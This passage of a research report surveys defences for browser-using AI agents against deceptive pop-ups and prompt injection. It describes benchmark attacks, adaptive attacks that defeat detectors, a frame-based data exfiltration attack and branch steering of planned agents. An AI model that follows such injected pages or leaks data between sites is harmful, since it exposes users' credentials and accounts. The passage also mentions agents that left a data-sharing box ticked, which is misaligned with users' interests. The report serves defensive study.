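None of these defences necessarily knows where a button leads.

| Defence | User's task | Screenshot | Markup | Proposed action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning or examples | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent receives it | The agent chooses it |
| WARD | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SnapGuard | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeAction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose two copies of the television shop show the same notice with the same "Continue" button. On one copy the button renews the session, and on the other it opens the attacker's page. If the two screenshots are identical, a detector D that receives only the screenshot x has to treat them alike:

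P(alarm | hostile page) = P(alarm | harmless page) = P(D(x) = alarm)

If a hostile notice looks the same to a detector as a genuine one, a better model cannot tell them apart, because the information that distinguishes the pages is not in its input. A stricter threshold doesn't help either, because it raises the probability of flagging each by the same amount. The detector can catch every such hostile notice only by also flagging every identical-looking genuine one.

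In practice, hostile and genuine notices often look somewhat different, so a screenshot detector can do better than this. But an attacker can copy the look of a genuine notice.

Giving a detector the user's task does not solve the problem, because renewing a session is a sensible step towards finding a price on both copies of the page. DeAction tries to predict what a click will do, but the best prediction it can make from the screenshot is that the button does what its label says. WARD can receive the page's markup, which may contain the address the button leads to. But an unfamiliar address is only a clue, and a detector must have learned to use it.

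### A test with ordinary-looking pop-ups

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested these defences on pages where the screenshot does not reveal the attacker's aim. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, uses ten websites, including Walmart, Booking.com and BBC News, with one ordinary task for each, such as finding the lowest price for a 55-inch television.

Each page shows one of six pop-ups. Two imitate a check that the visitor is human, two ask the visitor to sign in, and two ask for a permission or offer a browser add-on. The button starts a download, opens a false sign-in form or opens a page that asks for a permission. The researchers combined every site, pop-up and harmful outcome, and ran each combination three times:

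10 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 540 runs

They tested each defence with two agents, both using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of controls. A run counted as a compromise if the agent completed the harmful action before the defence raised an alarm or blocked a step.

The first results are for fixed attacks, which the researchers had not adjusted to any defence.

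| Defence | Compromise, screenshot-and-markup agent | Compromise, screenshot-only agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Warning from the 2024 pop-up study | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| Worked examples | 90.9% | 36.9% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| DeAction, with a smaller guard model | 70.4% | 60.9% |

WARD, which had caught every pop-up in its developers' tests, made almost no difference here. The same study also ran the same agent model on VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the harmful request openly. The screenshot-and-markup agent tried to follow the request in 98.8% of 171 runs without a defence, and in none with WARD, SnapGuard or DeAction. The wording of the pop-ups is the most obvious difference between the two sets of pages, and it probably explains most of WARD's failure.

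The worked examples taught the screenshot-only agent to dismiss pop-ups like those in the examples, but they didn't help the agent that also received a list of controls. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues don't establish why. The list may not be the reason, because the two agents also saw pages of different sizes and layouts.

SnapGuard had the lowest compromise rates, but nearly all its alarms came from the check on the image's uniformity, so they are weak evidence that it detected the deception. With the screenshot-only agent, it often raised the alarm only after the agent had reached the attacker's page. It still stopped every false sign-in and permission request. Downloads began with the first click, so the alarm often came too late, and about 131 of 180 went through.

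DeAction mostly stopped clicks on the pop-ups that offered notifications or a browser add-on, which had little to do with the users' tasks. A sign-in prompt or a human-verification check looks more like a necessary step, as the false prerequisite did in *LoginTrap*.

Some of DeAction's protection also came from blocking agents too readily. The researchers ran each defence three times on each of 20 harmless pages, half of which had an ordinary cookie banner. DeAction stopped the screenshot-and-markup agent in 43 of 60 runs and the screenshot-only agent in 5. None of the detectors raised a false alarm, but 20 pages are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

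Three of the other detectors in the study came from *WAInjectBench*, and none flagged any of the fixed attacks. They had been among the weakest in that earlier comparison, where two caught no attacks and the third caught about 3%, so their failure is little evidence of what a good detector could do. One of the three reads only the page's text, so it could not detect the planted words, which appeared only in the screenshot.

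### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed attack may overstate how well it works, because a real attacker can revise a page that fails. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues therefore had a language model revise the pop-ups against each defence separately. They told the model how the defence worked and gave it feedback after each attempt, but no access to the defence's code or internal parameters. The model could make at most ten attempts per page and could not change the user's task, the button's destination or the harmful action. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times.

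Adaptive attacks had an average compromise rate of 92.0% against the screenshot-and-markup agent, across 11 defences, and 91.9% against the screenshot-only agent, across 10. Fixed attacks averaged about 81% and 78%. Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed attacks, so most of the 92% is not due to adaptation.

Adaptation mattered most where a defence had worked:

- Against SnapGuard, compromise rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for the screenshot-and-markup agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% for the screenshot-only agent.
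- Against the worked examples, it rose from 36.9% to 69.8% for the screenshot-only agent.
- Against DeAction, it rose from 60.9% to 88.3% for the screenshot-only agent, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% for the other.

DeAction protected the screenshot-and-markup agent better than the other defences did, largely because it checks actions and often rejected the final step of granting a permission. That step is hard to justify as part of finding a price, however the page presents it. Checking actions helps less when the harmful step is typing into a form.

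Rates also rose by four to seven percentage points with the three detectors that had never raised an alarm. There were no alarms to avoid in these cases, so the revised pages were probably more persuasive to the agent.

WARD's developers also tested it against an adaptive attacker with ten attempts, and only 3% to 6% of cases got through. In AdaptiveVPI, more than 90% of runs ended in compromise. Both attackers had ten attempts, so the kind of attack probably matters more than the number of attempts. WARD's developers had trained it against the same kind of attacker they used to test it. WARD missed most of AdaptiveVPI's pages even before anyone revised them.

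Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in defences for text in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026). The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search and human attackers to tailor attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

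They argue that a collection of old attacks is a poor test, because a developer can block every attack in it without making the system much safer. Researchers made this mistake before with image-recognition programs. They published many defences against altered pictures, and others soon defeated them with variants of simple, known attacks.

These tests may assume an unusually determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and the attacker in AdaptiveVPI receives an explanation after each failure. Criminals attacking a closed product would usually learn less, but they can run a published defence on their own computers and may not need to test the target at all. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took the pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them on two other models behind the same defences, on average 84% to 95% of runs still ended in compromise.

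An adaptive test is better for judging whether a defence can withstand an attacker who targets it. A fixed test is still useful for estimating how well the defence protects against careless attackers, who reuse old pages and don't know which defence they face.

### How far the results apply

The agents in AdaptiveVPI used small open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seldom engaged with pop-ups in REEF, so products that use similarly capable models would probably be compromised much less often.

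The high compromise rates depend on weak agents, but WARD would still fail to flag these pages if the agent were stronger. It judges the page itself, whichever model the agent uses.

DeAction's results are a less reliable guide to what it can do, because Zhang, Zhong and colleagues replaced its original model, GPT-5.1 Instant, with Qwen3-VL-8B. DeAction's developers had found that this kind of change hurt its performance. The replacement could explain both the attacks it missed and the many harmless runs it stopped. The study does not show how DeAction would perform on these pop-ups with its original model.

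For the fixed attacks, the researchers also tested detectors and guards on recordings. They ran the agent without a defence, then checked at which step the defence would have intervened and ignored everything after it. This saves a lot of computing but leaves out DeAction's correction loop. In normal use, a blocked agent might return to the task or try another harmful action. The recordings don't show which it would do, so they can't be used to measure how much of the user's work would survive.

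Each website was a still picture with a working pop-up on top, so an agent that ignored the pop-up could make little progress. On a real site, an agent might close the pop-up and continue, which would make some of these attacks fail even without a defence.

Ten attempts is a small number, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues warn that an attacker could achieve higher rates than they report. But they tested each defence alone, and a page that gets past one layer of a product such as Claude Cowork may still be stopped by another.

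### The cost of false alarms

A developer could make the detector stricter. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tried this by training the larger version of WARD further on AdaptiveVPI's attack pages, and the compromise rate fell to 0% for both agents.

This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers do not describe separate pages for training and testing, so the detector may have been tested on pages it had learned from. Testing it on new websites would not have fixed this, since each of the six fixed pop-ups had the same wording on every site. The 0% also applies only to the fixed attacks, so it does not show how the new detector would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

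The retrained detector raised far more false alarms than the original. To measure this, the researchers replaced the misleading text in the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful outcomes. The original detector flagged 1.1% of these harmless pop-ups, while the retrained one flagged 38.9% with the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% with the screenshot-and-markup agent. On harmless versions of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, the retrained detector's false-alarm rates were 45.6% and 42.1%, up from zero.

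The detector seems to have learned what a pop-up looks like more than what makes one hostile. Training on more harmless pop-ups might reduce the problem, as it did for the original WARD, but could not eliminate it where harmless and hostile notices look the same and differ only in where the button leads.

These rates are worse in practice than they sound, because most pop-ups are harmless. Let p be the share of pop-ups that are hostile, r the share of hostile ones that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then:

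r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 pop-ups, one of which is hostile, and the detector catches it. The original WARD would often miss a hostile pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 999 harmless pop-ups | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 76.7% (retrained, screenshot-and-markup agent) | 766 | 0.13% |
| 38.9% (retrained, screenshot-only agent) | 389 | 0.26% |
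| 1.1% (original WARD on these harmless pop-ups) | 11 | 8% |
| 0.25% (original WARD on ordinary web tasks) | 2 or 3 | 29% |

Even in the best of these cases, most alarms are false. Nobody knows what share of pop-ups are hostile, but it may be far below one in 1,000. If it were one in 100,000, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.25% would raise about 250 false alarms for each real one.

How disruptive false alarms are depends on how the system responds to them. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes another detector that reads both the screenshot and the markup. When it flags a step, the task ends unless a person approves that step. With the retrained WARD, that rule would interrupt the user hundreds of times to stop one attack. DeAction instead asks the agent for a different action, which is less disruptive but doesn't help when a genuine notice blocks the page and the agent has to respond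 to it.

False alarms also add up within a page. Liu and colleagues give an example from their combined text detector, which wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. Their pages contained an average of 6.717 such texts. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless page is:

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%

An agent that visits several pages for one task would trigger false alarms even more often, so a detector with a low error rate per message can still interrupt a large share of ordinary tasks.

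## What limits can the browser and the user impose?

Some protections still work after a page has misled the model, because software outside the model enforces them. For example, a password manager that fills in a shop's password only on the shop's own site won't fill it in on a fake login page, even if the agent believes the page is real.

Product guides mix such protections with others that depend on the model's judgement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, point out that when an agent doesn't do something, a test often doesn't show whether it cannot or will not. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists both making purchases and following instructions from web content as prohibited. Software could block many purchases with a fixed rule, but no fixed rule reliably identifies an instruction in a web page, so the ban on following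 instructions probably depends on the model and its classifiers.

According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google's Chrome agent needs the user's approval for banking and medical sites on a fixed list. For purchases, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" first.

### Five limits applied to the television search

In the television search, a false notice covers the shop's prices, and its "Continue" button leads to a page the attacker runs.

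| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission for each site | A visit to the attacker's page without the user's approval | Harm on the shop's own site, and on any site the user approves |
| Logged-out browsing | Purchases with a saved card, and changes to the user's accounts | Downloads, and personal details typed into a false form |
| Blocked site categories | A further step to a listed site, such as the user's bank | The attacker's page, unless someone has already listed it |
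| Passwords tied to a site | The shop's password reaching the attacker's form | Other details the agent holds, and a password the user types by hand |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | A download, purchase or disclosure that the user refuses | Whatever the user approves, and actions the product doesn't treat as sensitive |

Site permissions work best when the user can name the sites in advance. In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, the user approves a plan that lists the sites, and the agent needs further approval to use any others. ChatGPT's desktop browser asks before using a new site unless the user has already allowed it or chosen a looser setting, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Site permissions work poorly for a price search because the agent finds many of the shops along the way. The user can restrict the agent to a few familiar shops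 and perhaps miss the lowest price, or approve unfamiliar shops as they come up, one of which may belong to the attacker.

A user who logs out before a price search loses little except any prices a shop reserves for members. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a mode in the retired Atlas browser in which the agent used no existing cookies. ChatGPT's cloud browser also starts without the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing sessions, according to Notebookcheck, but it keeps any session the user later starts there. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends running the extension in a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts.

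Claude in Chrome cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks before opening financial ones. Blocking sites by category does little against a new page that nobody has categorised. An organisation can instead allow only approved sites. This keeps the agent off the attacker's page without anyone having to identify it as hostile, but it also blocks every shop that isn't on the list.

Tying each password to a site protects most directly against false login pages. With 1Password's integration for Claude, the agent requests a login and the user approves the request in 1Password's desktop app. 1Password then fills in the password, but only on a page that matches a website saved with that login. The agent can see the login's title, username and saved websites, but never the password. The agent also stops reading the page until 1Password reports that it has submitted the form. If the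 submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before the agent starts reading again. 1Password also removes its menus from any tab the agent controls, so a misled agent cannot click them.

An agent that signs in through 1Password has no password to leak, unlike the agents in *LoginTrap*, which already held the details they leaked. The protection still works if the page also misleads the user, because approving the request doesn't change which sites can receive the password. 1Password acknowledges that a script on the genuine site can read the password once it is in the form, so an attacker who had altered the shop's code might still steal it. 1Password also doesn't control what the agent does after signing in.

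Confirmations cover more kinds of harm, because Claude in Chrome asks before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters potentially sensitive information, even on a site where the user has allowed all actions. However, one of Anthropic's two guides lists entering sensitive information as an action that needs explicit permission, and the other lists it as prohibited, so users can't be sure whether to expect a prompt or a refusal.

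### The same-origin policy

Under the same-origin policy, browsers let a script on one page read data from another only if both pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme, host and port. The secure and insecure versions of a page therefore have different origins, as do addresses with and without "www". If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and a hostile page in another, scripts on the hostile page cannot read the balance or the bank's cookies.

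The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading data on another, but it does not stop a person from copying a balance from one tab and pasting it into another. It does not stop a browser agent either, because the agent reads and types much as a person does. What the agent reads on one site can stay in its history and end up in a form on another. A hostile page whose scripts cannot read the bank's site can instead try to persuade the agent to supply the balance, and keeping the two sites separate then depends on the model's ability to resist persuasion.

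Data can cross that barrier without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on it. If the page contains a frame from another site, the summary may include that site's data, which the first site can then read.

### Seven browsers tested at the University of Washington

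Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built simple websites on two domains, placed some pages in frames inside others, and asked each agent about what it could read. They also asked each agent to type text into a page and to do whatever a page instructed.

| Product | Read frames from other sites | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
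| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four agents could both read another site's frame and enter text, the only abilities an attacker needs if an injection succeeds. The researchers describe an attack in which a hostile page displays a sensitive site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary, text on the page causes the agent to include the frame's contents and enter the summary in a form, which sends it to the attacker.

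The researchers carried out the whole attack only on Atlas. They also reversed it, so that a hostile frame obtained data from the page around it. The reversed version is more worrying because many sensitive sites refuse to appear in other sites' frames, while many ordinary pages contain frames with advertisements. If the false notice in the television search came from such an advertisement, its scripts could not read the shop's page, but an agent that read both could pass the user's name or address from the page to the advertisement.

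For Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet, the study shows that the attack would be possible if an injection worked, but the researchers found none that did. They tried only simple injections because finding better ones was not their aim. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt-injection attack. The only full demonstration was on Atlas, which has since been discontinued.

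Data could also cross between sites without frames. Copilot in Edge ignored frames but read several open tabs without asking. Comet combined facts from pages the user had visited earlier, so a false phone number from a phishing page could reappear when the user later asked for their bank's number. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude in Chrome could also run its own code inside pages and frames, which would make a successful injection more dangerous.

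The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. The researchers' later summary for the public, updated in April 2026, only advises caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer but more limited. These products have changed since February, and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can now act in Edge, so the ranking may no longer apply.

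### Should the same rule apply to agents?

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that does this. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes. Before the agent enters data from one site into another, SOPGuard requests the user's approval. In the researchers' tests, it eliminated violations of the policy and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

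Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that this rule blocks too little and too much. It doesn't stop an agent from posting private account details in a public comment on the same site, but it interrupts a user who wants laptop specifications from several shops collected in a note-taking app.

The SPIDES system relies on labels from website operators. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators mark which parts of their pages are trustworthy and who may read them. The agent's software hides untrusted text, such as customer reviews, behind a placeholder. The agent can ask to read it, but after that it needs the user's approval to click or submit anything on a trusted site.

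The researchers tested SPIDES with five recent models on 28 simulated sites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that an attacker controls the model's output once the model reads hostile text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which was designed only to stop leaks between sites. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

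SPIDES's perfect score depends on correct labels. In the television search, it would hide a false notice from an untrusted advertiser's frame, but not one that an attacker had inserted into the shop's own code, because the attacker could label it as trustworthy. Operators would also have to add the labels and keep them up to date.

### How Chrome limits its agent

Google's design includes a safeguard in case a web page misleads the model reading it. A planning model reads the page and proposes an action, then a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so a notice on the page cannot influence it directly. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model has to try something else, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

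Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. In the full design, a separate check that sees no page content lists the sites the agent may read and those where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds frames from any other site, so the agent would not see most advertisements. Parker says the first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a few weeks later that Gemini could still read frames from other sites.

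A false label could still get past these checks. After a click on "Continue", Chrome checks whether the new site is relevant to the task. An address unrelated to televisions should fail, but one that resembles a shop's might pass, because a price search can involve many unfamiliar shops. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input. The critic does not see the page, so the false notice cannot influence it directly, but it also cannot check whether the session has expired.

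Parker acknowledges that the checks can cause unnecessary friction but doesn't say how many attacks they stop or how many legitimate tasks they interrupt.

### A plan made before the agent sees the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter separation. It adapts CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents that work with text, to agents that operate a screen. One model writes the entire plan before the task begins and never sees the screen. A second model looks at the screen but can only answer questions written into the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where the search box is. Ordinary software then carries out the plan.

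The planning model can't predict what will happen, so its plan has to cover many possibilities. A plan for the television search might be to open the shop, close a cookie notice if there is one, type the screen size, sort by price and read the first result. The plans in the study contained about 40 branches on average, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that a given run did not use.

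This prevents a page from adding a new kind of action. If the plan has no step for sending email, hidden instructions to do so have no effect.

A false label can still mislead the agent within the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. When the plan required the position of the cookie notice, the second model gave the position of the advertisement, and the click took the agent to the attacker's site. Almost every browsing plan includes handling cookie notices, so the attacker didn't need to know much about the task. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's markup and using another model as a check. Neither reliably stopped the attack without also interfering with legitimate notices.

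The false "Continue" button could work in the same way if the plan included a step for clearing notices. The plan would still limit the harm because it has no step for typing a password, so the agent would not enter one on a false login page. But the agent might start a download with that first click, or continue its search on the attacker's site and report a false price.

The separation also makes the agent much less useful. Foerster and colleagues report that with it, the agent completed at most 62 (57%) of the 109 tasks that an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. This counts a task as completed if any of five plans worked, which assumes that someone can pick the right plan. With a single plan, the agent completed 31 of the 109 (28%). It also used 1.88 times as many tokens. Performance depended mostly on the planning model, so better models may reduce the loss.

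### What an approval prompt shows

Most of these designs ask the user when software cannot decide, but the user needs the right information to decide well. A prompt such as "Continue to restore your session?" would repeat the attacker's claim. If the prompt named the site behind the button, and took that name from the browser rather than from the page or the model's summary, the user could compare it with the shop's address. This check could still fail, because the site's name could resemble the shop's.

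Products differ in what they show users. Claude in Chrome's plan names the sites and describes the approach, but the guide doesn't specify whether a prompt for a single click shows where the link leads. 1Password's prompt shows the agent's stated reason for requesting a login, but 1Password treats that reason as untrusted and separately checks that the page matches the login. Chrome may prompt users to complete a purchase themselves, so they see the real checkout page.

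Frequent prompts can make people less careful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore security warnings and that repeated requests lead to less secure behaviour. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Someone who gave SPIDES ten such tasks a day would answer about 18 prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who always tells a safe request from an unsafe one, so their results don't include the mistakes a tired user would make.

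### People supervising an agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well people supervise agents. They built websites that each contained one of 16 dark patterns, and first tested six agents on them without supervision. The agents avoided many of the patterns but seldom recognised them. Two agents noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing information but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task.

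In the second part, 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised an agent on the other eight by watching recordings of it. The agent was Operator, a discontinued OpenAI product that had done best in the first part. Participants could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

By a simple average over the 16 patterns, people avoided the trick 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues' figures show an improvement in 10 of the 16 tasks, no change in four where everyone had already avoided the trick, and a decline in two, although they write that people did better in 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so most of the differences on individual tasks could be chance.

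The average combines tasks with very different results. In the first part, Operator had avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and paused to ask the user about the other five. Those five were also the ones that people supervising it avoided least often.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
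| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

If the recordings paused at the same points, people often approved the wrong action when the agent left the decision to them. Supervision still did better than working alone on four of the five, but stopping to ask doesn't protect users who approve the wrong action.

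Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the alternatives. Eight said they switched between reading the agent's written plan and watching its actions on the page, and often missed some of the actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some of the improvement came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, which avoided the dark pattern but left the task unfinished.

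The study used recordings and invented personal details, so people might be more attentive when their own money is at stake. They might also become less attentive after months of harmless prompts.

Unnecessary registration is the pattern most similar to a false sign-in notice in the television search. Only a quarter of the people supervising avoided it, and some said they considered having to register normal. Asking the user to approve a sign-in is therefore weak protection unless software also checks which site will receive the password. Users can judge a purchase more easily because they know which television they wanted and roughly what they were willing to pay.
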